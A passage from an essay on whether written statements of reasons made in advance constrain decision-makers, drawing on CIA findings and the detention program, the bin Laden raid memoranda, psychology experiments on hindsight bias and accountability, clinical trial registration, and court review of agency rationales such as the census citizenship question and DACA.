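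The Rendition Project's *Wrongfully Detained* argues that the CIA wrongfully held all 119 detainees, whether or not they met Bush's standard, because secret detention violated national and international law. Checking conduct against a finding can show whether officials stayed within their orders, but not whether those orders were lawful.

The count came too late to help the 26 detainees. With one known exception, the senators found no record that the agency had held anyone accountable for these detentions. In the case of Khalid al-Masri, a German citizen, the director took no action against the officer involved, reasoning that "mistakes should be expected in a business filled with uncertainty". The CIA points out that it did hold accountable those who gave flawed legal advice in that case.

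### What the memorandum left out

Bush's memorandum did not mention interrogation, but the CIA issued guidelines for interrogations "Conducted Pursuant to" it. Authority to detain arguably includes ordinary questioning, since a government that captures people planning attacks will want to question them. It is much harder to read that authority as covering waterboarding and a week without sleep. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, wrote that the authorities Bush approved in September 2001 did not authorize or contemplate coercive interrogation.

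The gap made it hard to establish later what Bush had approved. CIA records indicate that no officer briefed him on the specific techniques before April 2006. By then, the agency had used them on 38 of the 39 detainees known to have undergone them. Bush wrote in his autobiography that he had discussed the techniques with Tenet in 2002 and approved them. John Rizzo, a former acting general counsel of the CIA, disputed this in his own memoir. The agency admits that its records on this are incomplete. Anyone trying to settle the matter faces roughly the same problem the Church Committee faced in 1975, with conflicting recollections and no signed order.

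Officials disagreed about whether the program was a covert action. In written answers before his confirmation as director of national intelligence in 2009, Dennis Blair told senators that it was not, and that the rules for limiting notice to the Gang of Eight should therefore not have applied. He warned them that he did not yet have access to the classified details. That April, Hayden said in an interview that the interrogation program "began life as a covert action". Secrecy News (2009) reported both statements and called the discrepancy unresolved.

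The record now supports Hayden. CIA guidance from 2015, quoted by the ACLU (2015), declassified the fact that the program had been a covert action, authorized by the president through the September 2001 memorandum. That label determined who in Congress could learn about the program. Until September 6, 2006, when Bush publicly acknowledged it, the CIA kept details from all members of the Senate committee except its leaders. By then, 117 of the 119 detainees had entered CIA custody. The people able to object were the few who, like Nancy Pelosi, later argued with the agency about what its briefers had told them.

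### Memoranda for a raid

In the weeks before American commandos killed bin Laden at his compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in May 2011, four lawyers from the CIA, the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote memoranda on whether the raid would be legal. The journalist Charlie Savage described their work in 2015 in The New York Times and in his book *Power Wars*. The lawyers did their own research, wrote on secure laptops and exchanged paper drafts by courier, according to the ABA Journal's *4 federal lawyers OK'd raid in which Bin Laden was slain*.

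Government lawyers concluded that President Obama could send forces into Pakistan without its consent, explicitly authorize a mission to kill, wait until after the raid to tell Congress, and have bin Laden buried at sea (Democracy Now!'s *Lawyers Secretly Prepared Legal Framework for Bin Laden Raid*, 2015). Today's General Counsel's *Lawyers Pivotal In Bin Laden's Assassination* (2015) reports five memoranda and quotes Stephen Preston, the CIA's general counsel, on why the lawyers wanted a record of the rationale, "particularly if the operation goes terribly badly".

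Preston's remark makes the memoranda look like a defense prepared in advance, and a headline in the Times called them "legal cover". Marty Lederman, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, rejected that description in Just Security. He argued that the lawyers were doing the everyday work of government lawyers by identifying the legal limits on a proposal and advising their clients to stay within them.

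Both descriptions could be true, since a lawyer can reach an honest conclusion and also want proof of it in case of disaster. For anyone checking afterwards, it matters more whether the memoranda contained claims that could turn out to be false, and whether the lawyers were free to say no.

The question of Pakistan's consent did involve a testable claim. The United Nations Charter generally forbids a state to use force on another's territory without consent, but preserves the right of self-defense. To rely on that right, the United States had to show that force was necessary, which it would not have been if Pakistan was willing and able to deal with bin Laden itself. Asking Pakistan would have answered the question, but officials feared that its intelligence service was protecting bin Laden and would warn him. The legal conclusion therefore depended on that fear being reasonable. If the raid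 had failed and investigators had found that officials had no grounds for the fear, they could have used the lawyers' reasoning against the officials.

It is less clear that the lawyers could have said no. Savage reported that they believed they had "a trump card", because in their view a president could choose to violate international law when authorizing a covert action. Lederman thinks that view is mistaken and sees no sign that they relied on it. But lawyers with such an argument in reserve can more easily reach the convenient answer on other questions. Nobody consulted the attorney general until the day before the raid. Jack Goldsmith, who once ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, called this "very hard to understand or justify", while Lederman doubted that the White House was avoiding unwelcome advice.

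The memoranda addressed whether Obama was allowed to order the raid. Even if they were honest, they did not have to explain why he preferred it to the other proposals. The same legal analysis would have applied whether a president wanted to prevent attacks or to have a victory before an election.

The detention program is a more troubling example of a justification written early. In November 2001, four months before the CIA held its first detainee, its lawyers circulated a draft memorandum on how officers might defend themselves against a charge of torture. One possible defense was that torture had been necessary to save lives. The CIA says its lawyers were warning readers how untested this argument was. For years afterwards, agency officials justified the program by saying it had saved lives. They may well have believed it, but the agency's lawyers had identified the most useful justification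 before the program had any results.

Officials can therefore still choose the most presentable reason when they write one early, and they have more incentive to do so if they expect outsiders to read it. After reviewing the detention program, the CIA decided that it should plan every covert action on the assumption that it may leak. That is sensible, but it probably also encourages officials to write with future critics in mind.

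No one has tested the bin Laden memoranda, because the raid succeeded. The lawyers wrote them so that nobody would have to depend on memory, but the public knows them mainly through what more than six current and former officials recalled to Savage four years after the raid.

### Precise limits and broad aims

The CIA still detained people who did not meet Bush's standard, but Senate staff could use the standard to count them a decade later. Nobody could produce a similar count for Nicaragua, because an aim such as stopping the spread of revolution neither requires nor rules out any particular operation. The $24 million cap was precise, and it changed what the CIA did at the time, perhaps because an agency notices immediately when it runs out of money.

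The count depended on written records as well as exact wording. Two careful officers could easily disagree about whether someone posed a "continuing, serious threat", but the Senate staff could count violations because CIA officers had recorded that judgment about individual detainees in cables. Officers kept few formal records at the detention site that the study calls COBALT, which held more than half of the 119 detainees. The senators warned that a full accounting might be impossible, which is why their figures begin with "at least".

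A precise limit may also lead officials to do more of what it does not cover. The worst abuses in the detention program involved interrogation, which the memorandum did not address. When Congress cut off the intelligence agencies' support for the Contras, a White House staff that claimed to be exempt took over the work. Two cases don't establish a rule, but anyone drafting a finding should probably consider what it leaves out as carefully as how it is worded.

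### The operations nobody hears about

All of this evidence comes from an unrepresentative group of operations. Newspapers exposed the war in Nicaragua within months. The Senate's detention study grew out of an inquiry into the CIA's destruction of interrogation videotapes. A Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales to Iran. The bin Laden raid became public because it succeeded and the president wanted to announce it.

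A made-up example shows how badly this could mislead. Suppose presidents sign findings for 100 operations, and officials depart from the written purpose in 10 of them. Leaks and investigations reveal 5 of those 10 but only 3 of the other 90, because people have less reason to leak or investigate an operation that followed its finding. The public then knows of 8 operations, and officials departed from the purpose in 5 of them, so the rate of departure appears to be 63 percent when it is actually 10 percent.

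The true record could also be worse than the known one. Investigators need documents, so they rarely get far with an operation whose participants wrote little down or successfully destroyed what they wrote. An operation with a very vague finding may never look like a violation. Outsiders cannot tell which of the two biases is larger.

The known cases still show what can happen. One official's note is enough to show that a broad finding can stretch to cover a new operation. The figure of 26 out of 119 is also sounder than most examples, because the Senate staff tried to count every detainee, not just those who had complained or attracted a reporter's attention. But it covers only one program, which was investigated because something had gone wrong. To learn how often findings match conduct, someone with access to all of them, such as the intelligence committees, would have to check a random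 sample against what the agencies did.

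## Experiments on stating reasons before the outcome is known

Until someone checks a random sample of findings, the nearest substitute is laboratory experiments in psychology, where researchers can randomly assign people to write down their judgments. None of the experiments described here tested a presidential finding or anything close to one, but psychologists have studied parts of the idea separately, starting with how people remember their own forecasts.

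### Forecasts of Nixon's trips

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, used President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow to test how well people remember their own predictions. They gave Israeli university students a list of 15 possible outcomes for a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once, and asked them to estimate the probability of each. Weeks or months after the trip, they asked the students, without warning, to recall their estimates. Students who had forgotten a number were to give the one they would have chosen at the time. The students then marked which events they thought had happened.

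Of the 119 students who answered both times, about three-quarters tended to remember their original probabilities as higher than they were for events they believed had happened. The share was 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after several months. For events they thought had not happened, the tendency to remember lower probabilities was too weak to distinguish from chance. People who know an outcome tend to think they had expected it more than they did, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

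The students believed that about a tenth of the events they had rated as impossible had happened. Yet almost none of the events they remembered rating as unlikely had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that misremembering forecasts in this way would hinder learning. Someone who gave an event a 30 percent chance but remembers saying 50 may resolve to prepare for 50 percent risks in future, and so be unprepared again for the next 30 percent risk.

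Bernstein and colleagues (2016) credit this experiment and another by Fischhoff with launching the field. A 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues found a consistent but fairly modest bias. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence applied the Nixon experiment to the agency's own analysts, who rarely appear, "or allow themselves to appear", very surprised by events. The word "allow" matters because an analyst, unlike a student filling in a questionnaire, has a reputation to protect.

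The students could not have noticed the drift, because their changed memories felt genuine. The researchers could detect it only because they had kept the first questionnaire, which showed that the numbers the students remembered were not the ones they had originally given. This is the strongest experimental support for keeping a record made at the time.

It is less clear that writing down a forecast improves people's memory of it. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked 64 students who had made no forecasts what they would have predicted before the trips. About two-thirds of them gave numbers that were too high for events they thought had happened, compared with three-quarters of those who had written forecasts. The researchers concluded that there was "little evidence" that stating a prediction protects people from the bias. The comparison was rough because they had to measure the 64 students' answers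 against other people's forecasts. More importantly, nobody in either group saw an old answer sheet, so the experiment tested whether writing a forecast helps people remember it, not whether rereading it corrects their memory.

Other studies suggest that hindsight bias can be reduced. M. F. Davies reported in 1987 that it shrank when people recovered the perspective they had held before the outcome. In a 1988 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, neuropsychologists showed less of it if they first had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been right. Neither result shows that a written finding will reduce the bias in an official who never reads it again.

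Even an official who goes back to a finding may still misinterpret it. Reagan read the December finding in 1987 and still thought it covered more than the hostages. A student who wrote "30 percent" has much less room for reinterpretation. The Nixon study also measured expectations, so it applies directly to a claim like Brzezinski's that he had told Carter to expect a Soviet intervention. It offers only an analogy for claims about why someone wanted an operation, because it did not measure motives.

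### Explaining yourself before and after you decide

A record might also improve the decision itself, because people who expect to explain their reasons may think harder about them. Psychologists call that expectation "accountability", and its effect depends heavily on timing.

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 participants for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. They promised some participants complete confidentiality and told others that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant, who was a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they did not know. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before stating a position, and the other half stated a position first.

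Coders then scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. A participant who saw only one side of the death penalty scored 1. Someone who weighed disgust at the crime against the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3, and higher scores required connecting such considerations. These were the average scores:

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
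|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who had not yet taken a position, and could not guess what their listener wanted to hear, had to anticipate objections from any direction. Tetlock and colleagues call this preemptive self-criticism. Those who knew the listener's politics took the easier option of shifting their views toward the listener's. Once people had taken a position, expecting to defend it made their thinking simpler than that of people who expected no audience, and they concentrated on justifying themselves. Taking a position in private did not have this effect, so the simpler thinking came from the combination of a position and an audience.

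The gain was modest. Even the best group averaged barely above 2 on a scale of 7, and complex thoughts are not necessarily correct. But the pattern fits much other research. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the literature and concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn that they will have to answer for a judgment before they form any opinion. They should also not know the audience's views, and the audience should care about accuracy, know the subject reasonably well, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached the judgment than in what they decided. Under other conditions, accountability may do nothing or make a bias worse. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects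 on judgment and choice."

Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) reached a more positive conclusion in a broader survey, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*. They covered 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016 and found that accountability had many desirable effects on individual decisions, though they cautioned that the results do not always transfer to government. But in two experiments by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2023), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, making people justify how they reached their judgments did not change their accuracy or the strategies they used.

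Findings meet some of these conditions poorly. The law requires a president to sign before the operation starts, which can be well after he has made up his mind. If his staff draft the document at that point, his case belongs in the table's right-hand column. In January 1986 Reagan's advisers debated the Iran plan the day after he had signed a finding for it, an order of events that the experiments suggest is close to the worst possible. The members of Congress who read findings are also politicians whose opinions a president usually knows. Investigators or historians twenty years later are much closer to an audience with unknown views, but they can only influence a president's reasoning if he thinks about them.

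### Writing it down and sticking to it

People sometimes abandon a sound judgment because everyone around them disagrees. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences Upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) tested whether writing helps people resist. In the study, 101 students at New York University did the easy task of picking which of three lines matched another in length. On 24 of the 36 rounds, the other participants all appeared to choose the same wrong line. In one version, nobody sat face to face, and panels of lights displayed these answers, which the experimenters had faked.

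Students in this version who wrote nothing down went along with the group an average of 5.92 times. Those who first wrote their own answer on a child's erasable pad, and wiped it clean after each round, did so an average of 3.90 times. The average fell to 1.37 for students who wrote on an unsigned sheet of paper that they could throw away afterwards, and was 1.38 for those who signed the sheet and handed it to the experimenter.

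Students who wrote on the erasable pad were in roughly the position of a president who drafts his reasons and then burns them. The pad helped somewhat, perhaps because students could not misremember a first impression once they had written it down. A lasting record helped much more, even though no one was going to collect it. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with unsigned sheets behaved as if others could see what they had written. That would explain why signing the sheet added nothing, but the idea remains unconfirmed because each of these groups had only 11 to 13 students.

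In this experiment, the students' first judgment was nearly always right. Writing it down helped them stick to it, and presumably would also have helped them stick to a mistake. The 1989 accountability study shows the same trade-off. Participants who had time to think before committing themselves shifted their views toward those of a liberal or conservative listener, while those who had already taken a position barely changed theirs. Committing first made them less likely to pander, but it also narrowed their thinking.

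Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, 240 business students played executives who divided research money between a company's two divisions. After reading that the chosen division had done badly, students who had made the first choice gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. When someone else had made the first choice, students gave the division about $9 million.

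Having to answer for the result can make decision-makers more likely to persist with a failing policy. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision-makers committed the most resources to a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they faced a skeptical board. Tetlock gave Beck the example of President Johnson, who persisted in Vietnam, but added that other administrations retreat to limit their losses. Any signed record that ties a president to an operation could push him to continue it, because stopping would amount to admitting that the document was wrong.

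The effect of accountability seems to depend on what people expect to be judged on. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw found that people were less inclined to escalate if they expected others to judge how they had reached their decision. Expecting to be judged on the results did not help in the same way. Experiments comparing the two kinds of accountability on other tasks have been inconclusive, and *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review written for managers, points to gaps in the research that favors judging the process.

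The escalation studies do not show whether people cling to the course of action or to the reason they gave for it. The difference is crucial for a finding, because the record is meant to keep the reason fixed so that others can tell when the course of action no longer serves it. If a president wrote that he was selling missiles to free five hostages, and would stop if the first thousand missiles freed nobody, then stopping would be consistent with what he had signed. Writing such a condition into a finding seems a sensible way to reduce the risk of escalation, but this is an inference from the experiments, which did not test it.

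### Reasons people invent on the spot

All of this assumes that the person writing knows the real reason. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose, give reason to doubt that.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published the best-known experiment in *Science* in 2005. An experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face they found more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. On a few rounds he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these switches. When they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, with about as much detail and confidence as when they explained their real choices. Some praised features, such as earrings, that only the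 rejected woman had.

These people gave their reasons within moments of choosing, before they knew the outcome, and they were not lying. Judged by date alone, their explanations would pass as excellent contemporaneous records. The date on a finding can show that the president did not yet know how the operation would turn out, but it can't show that the stated purpose was his reason for approving it.

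In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested whether people could be fooled about their principles as well as about something as trivial as faces on cards. They had 160 people fill in a survey on moral questions, secretly reversed the wording of two statements each person had already rated, and then asked them to explain their answers. More than two-thirds accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first marked. People can evidently mistake a position written in a document for their own. A president who signs a statement of purpose drafted by his staff might later sincerely recall it as the reason he had all along.

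The experiments show that people can give convincing reasons that have no basis, but not how often they do so when nobody is tricking them. A president who has argued over an operation for weeks has many more chances to notice that a paper misstates his reasons than someone glancing at a photograph. An inaccurate written reason can still be useful, because investigators can compare it with a diary or with what the government did next, as they could with Reagan's January finding. They learn something from a mismatch that they could not learn from either source alone.

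### From students to presidents

According to *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022), which reports three Dutch experiments, 73 percent of earlier accountability studies mainly used student samples, and students show consistently larger effects than professionals do. The Dutch researchers wanted to study people who make judgments for a living, so they wrote a case and gave it to 77 professional regulators as well as 86 students. The case described a bankrupt semipublic organization whose chief executive might have mismanaged it, with nine pieces of evidence on each side.

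The regulators were more careful than the students, who made twice as many mistakes in recalling the evidence. Only 8 percent of the students made no mistakes, compared with almost half of the regulators. But like the students, the regulators were also biased by the order of the evidence, and judged the executive more harshly if they had read the incriminating evidence last.

The researchers had told some participants in these two groups that others would assess their judgments. The notice made no difference, apparently because people skimmed past it. In a third group, of 85 judges and other legal professionals, some participants instead expected to explain themselves face to face to colleagues and professors. They remembered more of the evidence and made fewer errors, but they did not weigh the two sides against each other more often, which was the measure closest to the complex thinking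 in the 1989 study. Accountability can therefore help experienced professionals if they notice it, though here it improved their grasp of the facts more than their reasoning.

*Do the Right Thing* studied working advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement and found effects that "diverge considerably" from laboratory results. Accountability could lead people to stress information that their own constituency would find acceptable instead of the most accurate information. Officials from the CIA, the State Department and the Pentagon also represent constituencies in meetings.

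The effects may also fade with repetition. *Does accountability always work?* (Roddel, 2021) describes University of Notre Dame research in which people found it hard to keep suppressing their biases from one decision to the next. A president who signs changes to the same finding over several years is in a similar position, with the added temptation to treat each new document as routine.

Politicians are also unusually good at managing impressions. Tetlock told Beck that there is a "big gap" between the laboratory and the world, where leaders answer to several audiences at once and actively try to influence them. A researcher can establish whether someone in an experiment is conforming, defending an earlier position or thinking self-critically. In politics, a refusal to change course can look rigid to one observer and principled to another, and skilled people are paid to promote the second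 view. The experimenter also decides who will hear the explanation and keeps the answer sheets, whereas a president can share a finding with only eight members of Congress, and an official can destroy it, as Poindexter did when he tore one up.

Lawyers may further widen the gap between these experiments and real decisions. The student in an experiment does the thinking, writes the reasons and expects to answer for them, but in a government or a large company different people may do each of these things. Lawyers draft a text meant to hold up when critics read it, and a president or chief executive signs it, perhaps after a short briefing. Knowing that someone may examine the document later probably makes the drafters think harder, but not necessarily the person who signs it.

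## Advance records in medicine and in court review of agencies

Medical researchers and government agencies provide a more realistic test of advance records than volunteers in a laboratory do. Both have to write down a plan or a reason at the outset, and outsiders can compare it with what they say once the results are in or a lawsuit has begun. If they are caught changing their story, researchers can lose a publication and agencies can lose a policy, while volunteers in an experiment lose little.

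### Registering a trial before its results

A trial of a heart drug might count deaths, heart attacks, strokes and hospital stays, each at several dates. The researchers are supposed to name the most important measure, the primary outcome, before they start. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guidance on reporting trials, tells them to base the size of the trial on that outcome.

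Researchers have to choose a trial's primary outcome before they see the results because chance alone can make some results look good. Suppose they test a useless treatment on 14 unrelated outcomes, using the customary threshold at which chance produces a "significant" difference 5 percent of the time. The probability that at least one outcome passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. The probability would be lower in a real trial because outcomes overlap, but researchers who could pick their primary outcome at the end would still have a good chance of finding something to report.

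Registration guards against this. Researchers enter their planned outcomes in a public database, which dates each version and keeps the old ones. Congress provided for the main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 1997. In 2005, leading medical journals announced that they would not consider unregistered trials.

Outcome switching means publishing different outcomes from those specified in advance. According to *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, researchers may drop a registered primary outcome, demote it to secondary, change when they measure it, promote a secondary outcome to primary, or introduce a new primary outcome. An official does much the same by dropping an objective that the operation failed to achieve and stressing one that it happened to achieve.

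### Heart trials before and after 2000

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only 2 (8 percent) did. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

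Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, almost half of the later trials might have reported a success, close to the old rate.

Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that this comparison cannot prove that registration caused the fall. Nobody assigned some trials to register and others not to, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit. NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could more confidently rule out some other explanations, such as tougher comparisons in the later trials, since 64 percent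 of those trials used a placebo, compared with 60 percent of the earlier ones.

Eighteen of the 25 later trials started in the 1990s, before ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public in February 2000, so many of them must have been registered after they had begun. Their investigators still committed themselves before publishing, but that is weaker than committing before the first patient enrolls. The drop is so large that registration probably explains some of it, but 55 trials are not enough to show how much.

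### Fifty-eight letters to the editor

Someone still has to check published trials against the registry. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the trial's protocol (its detailed plan), or with its registry entry if they could find no protocol from before the trial. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article disclosed the change.

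The articles left out 19 of the 97 primary outcomes and 367 of the 818 secondary outcomes that the researchers had specified in advance. They also added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new. In 58 of the 67 trials, the team found discrepancies that broke the CONSORT guidelines, which all five journals were listed as endorsing. It wrote a letter for publication about each of those 58 trials.

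| Journal | Trials checked | Trials needing a letter | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish letters, and the editors of *Annals*, which also published letters, cautioned readers against relying on the project's assessments. Only the *BMJ* corrected a trial's outcomes, issuing a formal correction to one trial.

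The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare an article with the registry and the protocol. This comparison took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial. Both the *New England Journal* and *JAMA* cited a lack of space, though their articles contained an average of three or four unannounced new outcomes.

The editors of *Annals* made a better argument, that outcomes chosen in advance can turn out to be wrong and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". A rule against all changes would produce worse science, but the guidelines allow changes that the article discloses, and authors disclosed only about 14 percent of the new outcomes. The counts give trivial and serious discrepancies equal weight, so they do not mean that 58 trials reached the wrong conclusion.

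Later studies have found the same problem elsewhere. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 trials (27 percent) in journals on digestive and liver disease. The most common was a change in when researchers measured the outcome, which could let them pick the date on which a treatment did best. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (2024) found that the primary outcomes in 124 of 466 publications (also 27 percent) did not match the registry at all, and another 98 matched only in part. Only four publications gave specific reasons for the differences.

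For comparison, *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a rate of 31 percent from 2009. These studies cover different fields and define discrepancies differently, so they cannot establish a trend, but they give little sign that registration has solved the problem. The changes also tend to make the treatment look better. In stroke trials, according to the same review, omitted outcomes were associated with negative findings and added outcomes with positive ones.

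*Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* reviewed 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement. The 13 trials registered in advance reported their methods best. Of these, 92 percent explained how they calculated the number of patients they needed, compared with 48 percent of the unregistered trials. This may be because careful researchers are more likely to register early. But only 4 of the 13 reported a single primary outcome that matched an unaltered registry entry.

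A record that nobody checks therefore seems to constrain researchers only modestly. The heart trials may have done better because NHLBI was directly involved in most of them and could notice a switch before publication. This is a guess, but it would explain why registration seems to have a much stronger effect in that study than in the others. The journals had a reason not to correct switches after publication, because a correction would have meant admitting that their own editors had missed something.

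### Holding agencies to their first explanation

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, people harmed by a federal agency's decision can ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary, and the court then examines the agency's reasons. The Chenery rule, named after a 1943 Supreme Court case, limits the agency to the reasons it gave when it acted, so its lawyers cannot defend the decision with new ones during the lawsuit.

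The agency must also hand over the administrative record, the materials that officials considered. Judges usually compare the explanation only with that record. They do not inquire into officials' thinking without a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", and they do not reject a stated reason merely because the agency may have had others.

No court reviews covert action findings this way. The Act does not cover a president's own decisions, and the people an operation harms would rarely know that a finding existed.

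### The citizenship question

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the secretary of commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He wrote in a memorandum that the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States, cities and advocacy groups sued. They expected households with noncitizens to avoid the census and some states to lose federal money and political representation as a result.

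Ross's memorandum was dated and public, and it gave a clear but misleading reason. In June 2018 the government gave the court its administrative record. Soon afterwards it added a second memorandum, in which Ross disclosed that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and that his department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The plaintiffs argued that the record must be incomplete. The court accepted this, and the two sides agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material.

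According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the fuller evidence showed that Ross had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no hint that he was thinking of voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted it and thought his task was to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department to request the question. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross had contacted the attorney general himself. Their letter drew heavily on contributions from Ross's staff and advisers. The lawyers then declined the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of getting the data.

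Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a majority of five on this point, concluded that the voting rights rationale "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back to the department. He did not hold that a citizenship question was unlawful, and elsewhere in the opinion he found that Ross had weighed the evidence reasonably. Ross lost because the only reason he gave did not explain his decision. Reagan's January 1986 finding might well have passed this test, since it listed freeing the hostages among its three purposes.

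Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. Because opponents can accuse any administration of bad motives, he foresaw "an endless morass of discovery and policy disputes". Roberts answered that courts rarely review such an extensive record and should rarely do so. But this also means that a department with an equally contrived reason would probably have won if its record had revealed less.

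The administration could have tried again with a better reason, but SCOTUSblog noted that it had repeatedly told the justices it needed to finalize the questionnaire by the end of that month. The 2020 census went ahead without the question.

### Nine months too late

The second case concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA). Since 2012, the program had let some 700,000 people who came to the United States as children and lacked legal status stay and work temporarily. In September 2017, Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security, ended it one day after the attorney general advised her that it was unlawful. Her memorandum gave no other reason.

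A federal court in Washington found that explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to produce a better one. Kirstjen Nielsen, who had succeeded Duke, left the original decision in place and gave three reasons for it. She repeated that the program was illegal. She added that even doubts about its legality justified ending it, and that there were policy reasons to end it, such as showing firm enforcement.

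Under the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), an agency at that point can explain its original reasoning more fully, or it can "deal with the problem afresh" by making a new decision, with new reasons and the proper procedure. Nielsen had done the first, so the Court held her to Duke's reason. It then found Duke's memorandum inadequate. The attorney general's legal objection concerned work permits and other benefits, and Duke had not considered ending those while keeping the protection from deportation. She had also not considered people who had built careers and families around the program.

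Rejecting Nielsen's policy reasons did not require proof that she was insincere. They may have been the administration's real reasons all along, but they came too late. This makes the Chenery rule fairly easy to apply. A judge could see what Nielsen had added by reading two memoranda, whereas the plaintiffs needed thousands of internal pages and a trial to expose Ross's pretext. However, the rule may also require a court to ignore a good reason.

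Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the Court should have considered Nielsen's memorandum. In his view, the rule restrains lawyers who invent arguments in court, not a cabinet secretary explaining her own department's policy. The government called requiring a new decision first "an idle and useless formality". The majority answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". When an agency has to decide again, it takes responsibility for the new reasons, the public can respond to them, and the agency's opponents don't have to "chase a moving target".

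### The same decision with better reasons

An agency that loses this way can often issue the same decision again with a better explanation. In the Chenery dispute, the Supreme Court in 1943 rejected the Securities and Exchange Commission's reasons for stopping a utility company's managers from profiting on shares they had bought during its reorganization. The commission reached the same result with new reasons, and in 1947 the Court upheld the decision.

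In June 2021 the Biden administration's Department of Homeland Security ended a policy that made many asylum seekers wait in Mexico for their hearings, and a court in Texas overturned that decision. In October, on the Friday before the appeal hearing, the department issued two more memoranda. The Fifth Circuit described them in *State of Texas v. Biden* (2021) as "much longer documents" that purported to end the program a second time. The Supreme Court accepted them as a new decision the following year (Willamette Law Online, *Biden v. Texas*, 2022). But Margulies (2022) pointed out in *Supreme Court Eases Biden's Way to Ending "Remain in Mexico" Program* that a trial court still had to decide whether the new explanation was adequate.

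Officials who know which gaps a judge found in their explanation can fill them without reconsidering the decision, so a second explanation may be longer but no more honest. Still, in a 1990 study of federal appeals, the law professors Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found that challengers eventually won major changes in about 40 percent of the cases that courts had sent back to agencies.

Delay can matter as much as the final result. Justice Samuel Alito complained in the DACA case that the courts had prevented the program's repeal "during an entire Presidential term" without finding that the government lacked the power to repeal it. *SCOTUS Strikes Down DACA Rescission*, published by the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors less immigration, quotes him with approval. His concern about who should make policy is reasonable. His complaint also shows that the delay from having to explain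 a decision properly can be a heavy penalty, even when the agency is free to make the same decision again.

### Google's missing chats

People who expect outsiders to read their records may keep fewer of them. William Harvey did this in 1962 when he cut the words about liquidating Cuban leaders from a request. American courts have documented similar behavior at Google on a much larger scale.

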